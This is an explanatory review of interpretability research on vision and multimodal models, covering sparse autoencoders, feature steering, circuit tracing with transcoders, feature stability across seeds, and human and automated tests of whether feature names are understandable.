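One patch of a church tower, for example, matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a large tower with clocks. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch. Its judgements agreed substantially with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Averaged over 15 LMMs and all layers, 68% of image tokens counted as interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a comparison with the model's input word vectors. The standard is lenient, since a word for something elsewhere in the picture also counts, but it was the same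 for all three methods.

The logit lens does worse because it is built to predict what comes next, as pictures of printed text show. On a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned words like "potato", which often follows "couch".

LatentLens found fewer interpretable tokens in some ready-made models, averaging only 33% to 35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the worst drops to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Rescaling each dimension removed these "hub neighbours", and the share of interpretable tokens then stayed between roughly 50% and 80% at every layer. They haven't studied whether the words LatentLens finds affect the model's answers, so the evidence is so far correlational, as it is with probing.

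### How a sparse autoencoder works

A vector may represent several concepts at once, and a list of its nearest words doesn't separate them. Looking at its individual entries, or neurons, doesn't help much either, because one neuron often responds to unrelated things such as cellphones and rulers. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions that combine many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions.

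For an activation x, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and b is a learned offset. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has dimensions, so a sparsity rule is needed to keep most strengths at 0. The simplest rule adds a penalty to the training loss:

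loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

A common alternative, TopK, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose x = (3, 4.5), the offset is 0, and the dictionary contains "stripes" = (1, 0), "horse" = (0, 1) and "zebra" = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the three strengths are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. TopK with K = 1 keeps only "zebra", and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09.

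With the penalty instead, and λ = 0.1, using "zebra" alone gives a loss of 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63. Using "stripes" and "horse" together rebuilds x exactly, but their strengths add up to 7.5, so the loss is higher, at 0.75. With λ = 0.01, the pair has the lower loss, 0.075 compared with 0.144 for "zebra". The number of concepts found in the activation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

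### When image tokens start to resemble text

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to find where image tokens begin to share features with text in the backbone. They built an LMM from a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen Gemma-2-2b, and trained only a linear projector between them. Since the language model hadn't changed, they could analyse it with SAEs that other researchers had already trained on its text activations.

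If an image token uses the same features as text, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on text should reconstruct it accurately from only a few of them, and the descriptions of its strongest features should match something in the image. Venhoff and colleagues tested this, using GPT-4o to check the descriptions. Reconstruction accuracy, the number of active features and the rate of matching descriptions all levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The researchers conclude that image representations are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer.

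This seems to contradict LatentLens, which found readable image tokens even at the input. The results probably differ because Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens with text features from the same layer, while LatentLens could match them to text from any layer. Image tokens at the input were usually closest to text vectors from layer 8 or 16. If image tokens enter the backbone in a form that text reaches only after several layers, an SAE for early-layer text will fail on them even though they hold readable content.

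This may not explain the whole difference, since it would predict a layer earlier than 18. Venhoff and colleagues also tested only one small LMM, which scored 72.6% on POPE, compared with 87% for LLaVA-1.5.

### Scoring features for coherence

A dictionary entry is useful for interpretation only if it stands for one thing. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this with a monosemanticity score. For each feature, they rescale its activations over a large set of images to run from 0 to 1. They also compute the cosine similarity s between every two images, using the vectors of a separate encoder, DINOv2. The score is the average similarity, with each pair of images n and m weighted by the product of their activations a:

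MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koala photographs and 0.1 on a truck. If the koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the truck, the score is 0.738 / 0.98 = 0.75. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that is inactive on most images could never score near 1, but some of the reported features do.

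To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people 1,000 pairs of image sets and asked which set in each pair looked more focused on the same thing. Each set contained the 16 images that most activated one neuron or feature. The majority agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two sets' scores were nearly equal and well above 90% when they were far apart. The score therefore tracks how alike the images look to people, which isn't the same as whether people can say what the feature means.

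In the CLIP model studied, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. But the average over all features never exceeded 0.23 in the main comparison.

The original neurons were also almost certain to score low. They tend to be active to some degree on every image, so the weighted average covers nearly all pairs of images and is close to the similarity of two random photographs. This would explain why the neurons' scores are almost identical (0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004). The gap between the neurons' scores and those of the SAE features shows that the features respond to fewer and more similar images, but it probably exaggerates how mixed the neurons' responses are.

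More coherent features also explain less of the activation. When each image could use only one feature, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE explained 31.3% of the variance in CLIP's final layer. With 50 features per image, it explained 74.9%, and the average score fell to 0.07.

### Steering LLaVA through CLIP features

Pach and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the text an LMM generates. They placed an SAE between the CLIP encoder and the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, set one feature to a fixed value for every image token, and passed the decoded vectors to the projector. They left the language backbone unchanged.

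Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA wrote one that mentioned the colour white. Turning up a feature that responds to pencils gave the poem attributes of pencils and eventually made it only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. With a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but still described the strawberries.

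In a larger test, LLaVA named what was in the picture in one word, and the word was scored by its CLIP similarity to the images that most activated the steered feature. Across 1,000 features with the white image, steering raised the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. A random pairing of a photograph and a class name scores 0.185 and a correct pairing scores 0.283, so the steered words usually suited the feature quite well.

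As with the gaze heads, successful steering doesn't show that LLaVA relies on the feature in ordinary use, because a real pencil doesn't activate a pencil feature at full strength in every image patch.

### Grouping features into broader concepts

An ordinary SAE gives a flat list, in which "truck" and "jeep" are as unrelated as "truck" and "koala". Matryoshka SAEs, which Pach and colleagues also used, add some structure by requiring the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation alone, so it tends to learn general concepts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAE++* that the later levels reuse those early entries, so a bad one affects every level.

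SAE++ instead trains a second SAE on the first one's dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a vector in activation space, so the second SAE can take the entries as input and rebuild each one from a few broader directions. "Truck" and "jeep" can then share the parent "vehicle". The two SAEs train together, with the second one's loss added to the first one's.

Zhao and colleagues measure whether a parent's children belong together by averaging the image vectors for each child, weighted by its activations, and computing the mean cosine similarity between the children. SAE++ had the highest average in all twelve combinations of three LMMs and four datasets. For Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a Matryoshka SAE. But standard clustering of the first SAE's entries already gave 0.70, so the second SAE isn't needed for much of the coherence. The median in this setting was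 almost exactly 1, which is suspiciously high and may mean that many groups contain near-duplicates of one feature instead of distinct but related features, such as different kinds of vehicle.

The steering results are more convincing because they include a random control. Zhao and colleagues chose ten parent concepts and 100 COCO images for each, then raised or lowered all of a parent's children together in Qwen3-VL-4B. Four language models judged whether the concept had appeared in or disappeared from the text. The table gives the average success rates.

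| What the researchers steered | Concept inserted (%) | Concept suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Random concepts | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Matryoshka SAE group | 40.9 | 23.6 |
| Best single child in SAE++ | 59.9 | 34.1 |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0 | 40.1 |

A single well-chosen feature produced most of the effect, and the rest of the group added 11 points for insertion and 6 for suppression. Removing a concept was much harder than adding one. The picture still contained the object, so other features or later layers could presumably supply the concept.

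### From features to circuits

An SAE describes what a layer contains but not how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, address this in Gemma-3-4B with transcoders. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input it predicts what an MLP layer will output from that input:

z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc ) )

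TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the backbone's 34 MLPs and kept the 48 strongest features per token. This turns each MLP's computation into a short list of features that read from the residual stream and write back to it. The transcoder's error, MLP(x) − TC(x), goes into a separate error node.

They use the transcoders to build an attribution graph, which describes how the model processed one particular image and prompt.

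1. Run the model and record the active features at every layer and token.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the other nonlinear steps at the values they had in that run. The effect of one feature on a later one is then simply proportional to its activation.
3. For each source feature s and later target t, compute the contribution A = a · w. Here a is the activation of s, and w is how much the input to t rises for each unit of s.
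4. Discard the nodes and links with little influence on the output.
5. Have people look at the images and texts that most activate each remaining feature, name the features and merge those that seem to do the same job.

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Mars" feature, it contributes 2. If a "red" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node contributes −0.4, the input to "Mars" is 2.2.

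Freezing the attention makes this arithmetic possible, but the resulting attribution graph can show what information moved between tokens, not why a head attended where it did. That omission is important for the binding and gaze heads in Qwen3-VL, which worked by determining where later tokens attended.

The feature names are uncertain too. Yang and colleagues named features on image tokens partly by using the vision encoder's attention maps, which they say sometimes fail to show the relevant region.

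### Visual arithmetic and the sixth finger

One graph traces how the model processes a picture of an incomplete sum. Early features responded to numerals, including one for numbers from 0 to 5. Other features responded to groups of three objects, and one responded to charts, with attention roughly on the 3 on the axis. In the main text, Yang and colleagues say the model seems to do part of the addition with visual features, because a visual feature for the result appears in the middle layers. In the appendix, they suggest that a group of non-visual features for mathematical operations performs the addition. They also acknowledge that they can't easily tell features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result, so the graph doesn't settle where the addition happens.

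Another graph traces the well-known error of saying that a six-fingered hand has five fingers. Shown such a hand, the model completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5, and it rated 6 no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. The graph led from the image tokens through a visual feature for a hand, together with the number five, to the output "5". The model seems to have recognized a hand and given the usual number without counting. This is similar to the model that calls every banana yellow, except that here the association starts from the picture.

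It is less clear what happened to the sixth finger. The main text describes visual features for "6" as suppressed, but the researchers report in the appendix that they found no feature for six. They lean towards thinking that the encoder failed to register the extra finger. The missing feature is weak evidence for this, because it could have been among the nodes they discarded, in an error node, or absent from the dictionary.

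To check the graphs, they changed features and watched the output. Changing a feature's activation from z to v adds (v − z) times the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. With an image of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", they turned off the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and turned on features from a graph for Earth. The later features and the output changed to Earth.

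This is good evidence that these features can control the answer, but Yang and colleagues judged the results by inspection and didn't report success rates. They also ran every intervention on a copy of Gemma-3 in which transcoders replaced the MLPs, so the original model might respond differently, especially where the transcoders are inaccurate.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The usual measure of a dictionary's accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained:

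FVU = Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the reconstruction and ȳ is the average value. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and always guessing the average gives an FVU of 1. With the 20 features per image that Pach and colleagues preferred, the FVU for CLIP's final layer was about 0.33. The features therefore missed about a third of the variation, and the missing part isn't necessarily noise.

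Yang and colleagues found that transcoders trained on text and images had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in every layer than transcoders trained only on text. They take this as a sign that visual data makes the features easier to explain. But they tested each kind of transcoder on the kind of data it was trained on, so the FVU may be lower because image tokens are easier to predict.

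Many dictionary entries are also "dead", meaning they hardly ever activate. These were much more common in Gemma-3's early layers than in its middle ones. Yang and colleagues also often saw several near-identical visual features active at once. Dictionary size is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts in the model.

### Different seeds, different features

If features belong to the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones, even with different random seeds. To check this, researchers usually match each entry in one SAE's dictionary to the most similar entry in the other's and average the cosine similarities. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that standard SAEs often score poorly on this measure. It attributes part of the problem to the encoder and decoder learning separately, and finds that aligning them makes the dictionaries more stable.

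Even two entries with the same direction can be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes them. Li paired the features of two SAEs by direction, subtracted a feature's contribution from every token, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Li then did the same with its partner from the other SAE, which gave a change δ′. The removal "carries over" if

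Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

Li tested 640 features in each of three settings, pairing each feature with its match in each of four other SAEs. A match barely passes if its effect has the right direction but half the size.

| Encoder and layer | Dictionary size | Active features per token | FVU | Removal carries over (%) | Carries over to all four SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 0.105 | 11.9 | 50 of 640 |
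| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 0.096 | 41.3 | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 0.045 | 69.9 | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches are unlikely to be chance. But even in the best setting, 30% of pairs failed, and more than 40% of features failed with at least one of the other SAEs. A low FVU doesn't guarantee stable features. The SAEs for DINOv2's layer 6 left only about a tenth of the variance unexplained, yet few of their features carried over. Doubling the dictionary size at DINOv2's layer 11 reduced the share that carried over from 69.9% to 40.5%. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might give more stable features.

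Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. Groups of unstable features also tend to cover the same few dimensions from one seed to the next, even though each SAE divides those dimensions up differently.

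This doesn't show that the individual features are reproducible. When Li replaced each single partner with a weighted combination of the second SAE's features, the number of successful pairs at DINOv2's layer 11 rose only from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560. Before naming a feature and building an explanation on it, researchers should check that it reappears with another seed.

### Strong activation and causal effect

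Researchers usually name a feature after the images that activate it most, and often assume that the most active features matter most to the output. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang et al., 2026) calls this the activation-magnitude assumption and argues that it is wrong. A unit can be strongly active without the model using it for a given concept, and a negative activation can make a concept more likely. The problem is worst when the model makes a mistake, because its conclusion then differs from what is in the image.

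MICLIP learns a linear map from a vision model's activations into CLIP's space of images and texts. Training pulls each activation towards the image that caused it and the label the model predicted, whether or not the label was correct. Researchers can then pass a single neuron or SAE feature through the map and compare the result with the vector for a word such as "fox".

For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues took the five units that matched it best, then either doubled their activations or set them to zero. If the units promote the class, doubling should raise accuracy and zeroing should lower it. The table compares the units selected with MICLIP to the most active units. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after doubling and after zeroing.

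| Model | Units | Most active | Chosen by MICLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | neurons | +2.3 / −9.0 | +5.3 / −17.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | neurons | −0.2 / −1.4 | +0.2 / 0.0 |
| CLIP | neurons | −8.1 / −23.3 | +1.1 / −1.5 |
| ResNet-50 | SAE features | +4.3 / −12.0 | +3.9 / −11.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | SAE features | +3.7 / −22.8 | +5.6 / −32.0 |
| CLIP | SAE features | +0.4 / −15.9 | +5.9 / −17.7 |

The neurons in CLIP are the best example of what Shi and colleagues have in mind. Removing the most active ones lowered accuracy by 23 points, so the model clearly depends on them, but doubling their activations also lowered it by 8. They evidently do more than promote the class. They may be highly active for every image, like the massive activations in attention sinks. Changing the neurons MICLIP chose moved accuracy in the expected directions, but by too little for those neurons to be very important.

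Activation is a much better guide to SAE features. The most active features passed both tests in all three models, and in ResNet-50 they did slightly better than MICLIP's. CLIP-Dissect, an older method that also relies on activations, came close to MICLIP on the ViT (+5.0 and −27.8). So the assumption often holds for SAE features, but a researcher can't tell in advance when it will fail.

Shi and colleagues tested only models that classify images, where the concept and the output are the same thing. In an LMM, a "hand" feature might affect the word "hand", the number of fingers or nothing, so the images that activate it most are even weaker evidence of what it does. Researchers can measure its effect by removing it and recording the change in each word's probability, as in a deletion test, with random features of similar strength as the baseline.

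## Can people and other models say what a feature means?

Researchers can measure how a feature affects a model's output without knowing what the feature stands for, but they have to ask people to find out whether it means anything to them. Such tests are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use multimodal models instead, and then have to check those models' answers.

### Choosing between two images

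The largest early study is *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (one neuron or channel of a network) and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images activated it more, so chance accuracy was 50%.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. People did not understand units better in larger models or in models trained on more data. Synthetic images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped less than photographs.

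The 80% figure overstates how clear the units are, because the new images were the most and least activating ones in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. People had apparently learned what a unit's most activating images look like, but little about how it responds to other images.

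Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this test. If the least activating examples all show corn and one of the two new images shows corn, a participant can pick the other image without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure how much this helps, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

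The original study scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's own baseline and get 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But the models are about equal when each gain is measured as a share of the points available above the baseline. ResNet-50 had 40 points left to gain and ViT-B/32 had 46, and each gained a little under 60% of them. The baselines differ by more than the published scores did, so the test can't rank models this close.

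### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. They compared six vision transformers: two trained on labels (ViT-S and the larger ViT-B) and four foundation models of ViT-B's size (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP). For each model, they trained an SAE on the last layer and tested the SAE's features instead of the model's neurons.

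To choose comparable features, they took 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories and trained a simple classifier on each model's output. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in those photographs. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

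The click score compares the clicked point with a RISE heatmap of the feature's activation in the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 70% of the pixels lie below the mean activation and p_μ is 0.7. A click at the 94th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.3 = 0.9. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25, and a click exactly at the mean scores 0.5.

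Clicks at random points score 0.75 − 0.5p_μ on average, or 0.4 in this example. This equals 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, only if the mean is also the median. The score is therefore slightly too low for features that are active in a small area, which matters for one of the study's main findings.

The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and crops around the feature's strongest points, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model that turns sentences into vectors. The table gives click scores as percentages.

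| Model | Trained on | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

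ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but those features had the lowest click score, the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. The differences in confidence are small, but they don't follow the differences in understanding. Finding DINOv2's features easy to name is probably not a sign that the names are right.

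### How secure is the gap?

The click results depend on the heatmaps used as the correct answers. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom, so the finding that these two score low is better supported than the general claim about foundation models.

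The gap in plausibility is more robust. Both label-trained models still scored higher than all four foundation models when any of six other scorers replaced CLIP, which was also one of the models under test and could have favoured its own features. With BLIP as the scorer, CLIP dropped to fifth place.

The use of ImageNet may also favour the label-trained models. The photographs and the SAEs' training data both came from ImageNet, and the features selected were those most useful for predicting its labels. Training a network to predict labels strongly encourages features that match nameable categories. Foundation models learn from much broader data, and this procedure may have missed some of their clearest features.

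Unstable features don't explain the gap. Between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of features reappeared in an SAE trained with another random seed, and counting only those features changed each model's click score by at most 3.3 points. Differences in how much each SAE leaves out are harder to rule out as a cause. The SAEs for the two label-trained models explained about 71% of the variance, compared with 90% for SigLIP. Colin and colleagues point out that worse reconstruction should, if anything, put the label-trained models at a disadvantage. But Pach and colleagues found that CLIP SAEs with more coherent features explained less of the activation, so an SAE that leaves more out might also be easier to understand.

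### Capability and locality

A model's performance on standard tasks didn't significantly predict how well people understood its features. Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that the two are unrelated. With six models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value exceeds about 0.81. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with segmentation were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so the data are also compatible with a substantial trade-off. Only the correlations with performance at grouping patches into objects were close to zero.

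Locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activation is within the image, was a much better predictor. The study measures it on a heatmap x of n pixels with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. On a four-pixel map, H is 1 if a single pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are.

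Across the six models, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The paper labels these as rank correlations, but they are probably Pearson correlations, because six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.91. It makes sense that a feature active on a beak is easier for people to point at and name than one active over half the scene.

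Part of the relationship could come from how the variables were measured, because RISE heatmaps determine locality, the correct clicks and the crops used for plausibility. The click formula itself doesn't explain the relationship, because it puts local features at a disadvantage. Agreement is the cleanest of the three measures because its score uses no heatmap, but its correlation is only just significant (p = 0.048).

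Zimmermann and colleagues had earlier found no reliable link between how local or sparse a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier one compared individual neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, and its participants never had to say where a unit was active.

Models that matched people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also tended to have more understandable features. The correlations were about 0.85 on one dataset but not significant on another. The paper reports 33 correlations, so we would expect one or two to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Locality is the more promising explanation. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score is almost nine points above DINOv2's. But the two models differ in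 other ways, so showing that locality is the cause would require training the same model with and without the locality objective.

### Letting a model name the features

Each model has thousands of features, so testing them all on people is impractical. The usual automated method is to show a multimodal model the images that most activate a feature and ask it what they have in common. A second model, the simulator, then uses only this description to predict how active the feature will be on other inputs. A good description should lead to accurate predictions. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this method to neurons that respond to images, text or both, and reports that the predictions in its examples match the real activations.

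Such checks can be too easy to pass. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses one model, Gemma4-12b, as both explainer and simulator, so it may make the same mistakes in both roles. The explainer also receives captions of image patches instead of the patches themselves. One feature of a DINO model activated at 5 on a patch of grass and 6 on a patch of cloudy sky. If the two patches share a texture or a position in the frame, the captions may not mention it.

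*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tests each feature's name on new images that strongly activate it, mixed with random ones. In early results, showing the explainer attention heatmaps as well as the images raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.2. But random images make the test lenient. The name "dogs" would score well for a feature that responds only to spaniels, because few random images contain a dog.

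Alternatively, the explainer can run experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which gives GPT-4V tools and prompts it to explain a neuron. MAIA can look up the 15 ImageNet images that most activate the neuron, generate new images, and edit existing ones, for example by putting antelope horns on a horse. It revises its hypothesis after each experiment. It can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe the results without being given the hypothesis.

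Rott Shaham and colleagues tested the names by having GPT-4 write prompts for images that should activate each neuron and for neutral images, then generating the images and measuring the activations. MAIA's names predicted activation better than those of MILAN, an older method that uses only the images that activate a neuron most, and often did about as well as names from human experts. The tests covered 100 neurons from each of ResNet-152, DINO and a CLIP model, and artificial neurons built to respond to a known concept. MAIA still needed human supervision because it tended to look for evidence that confirmed its hypotheses and to draw conclusions from a few images.

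### Names for the whole range of activations

Generating images from a name can show that images matching the name activate the neuron, but not that the name covers everything that activates it. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to images of Dalmatians, but also responds at half strength to every other spotted animal. The name "Dalmatian" would pass the test but miss most of what the neuron responds to.

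*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the named concept across all of ImageNet's validation images. Labelling every image by hand would have cost an estimated $108,000. The study reduced this to $720 by showing raters mainly the images that would most affect the result, and by combining their ratings using a method that allows for mistakes. It covered 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers.

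| Naming method | How it works | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches activations to a list of concepts using CLIP | 0.160 |
| MAIA | agent that runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | matches activations to dataset labels | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | language model describes the top images | 0.120 |

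MAIA did no better than much simpler methods. A correlation of 0.125 means the name accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the neuron's activation, and even the best method accounts for only about 4%. Raters made mistakes about 13% of the time, which lowers all the scores, but an automatic version of the test also gave low correlations. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the methods based on language models focus too much on the strongest activations, which makes the names they produce too specific, and that the quality of these names varies more from neuron to neuron.

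The winning method had an advantage because it learned its concepts from SigLIP, which also helped to choose the images and, in half of the results, to combine the ratings. The method still came first when SigLIP wasn't used to combine them.

These low scores may not apply to SAE features. A feature that stands for one thing might be easier to name briefly than a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore expect language models to do better on SAE features, but they didn't test this. Cost is also an obstacle. MAIA's descriptions cost $65 for 100 neurons in one classifier and $116 for 100 in the other, and its first run produced no description for roughly 10 neurons in the first and 20 in the second.

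### An agent that tests its own conclusion

SAIA, a successor to MAIA, is designed to avoid settling on a conclusion too early. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses it to find which attributes a whole model relies on, rather than to name single neurons. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, such as "this model recognizes teddy bears mainly in educational settings", it generates new images with and without the attribute, in this case an educational setting. If the model's scores for the two groups don't differ enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments. Most runs end after two to four rounds.

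The test set consists of 130 artificial models with known dependencies. Each one combines an object detector with a check for an attribute, and lowers the detector's score when the attribute is missing. For example, a bird detector might give lower scores to birds away from the beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better than MAIA's did, and improved with each round. When GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the truth, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time.

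Combinations of attributes were harder. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model required both (for example, a bench that is wooden and on a beach), but in only 20% when either one was enough. MAIA never found both. There were only five models of each kind, so the percentages are rough. An agent that has found one sufficient attribute has little reason to look for another, which resembles the problem of redundant evidence in deletion tests.

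On real models, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognize teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Using the classroom is reasonable, because a photograph of an adult in a park contains little to identify a teacher. The crosswalk finding is more worrying, because people are still pedestrians when there is no crosswalk. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the generated images. They also suspect that the agent's expectations limit which hypotheses it considers, because it did worse on planted dependencies that contradict common associations.

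Multimodal models can also judge heatmaps. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) blacked out everything a heatmap marked as unimportant and asked a model to score how well the visible part supported the classifier's label. The model's scores correlated with the researchers' scores at 0.50 to 0.54, while the researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.71. The researchers accepted 79% to 86% of the model's written justifications. Both comparisons concern plausibility, so they don't show whether the heatmaps were faithful to the classifier.

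### Classifiers built from prototypes

All these methods explain a model after training. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a classifier on a foundation model so that the explanation is the same calculation that produces the prediction. The classifier, ProtoFM, keeps an encoder such as DINOv2 frozen and trains only about 1.3 million parameters on top of it. These include prototypes, learned vectors meant to represent visual concepts such as a bird's breast.

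ProtoFM compares every patch of the image with every prototype. The strength of a prototype, h, is the average similarity of its best-matching patches. The score for a class d is then a weighted sum over the prototypes:

score(d) = Σₙ W(d, n) · h(n)

The weights W can't be negative, so each prototype can only add to a class's score. If "breast" has a strength of 0.8 and a weight of 5, and "beak" has a strength of 0.6 and a weight of 3, they contribute 4.0 and 1.8 to a total of 5.8. An explanation listing only "breast" would cover 69% of the score. Turbé and colleagues recommend always reporting this percentage, because explanations from older prototype classifiers often show a few prototypes that together account for less than half of the prediction.

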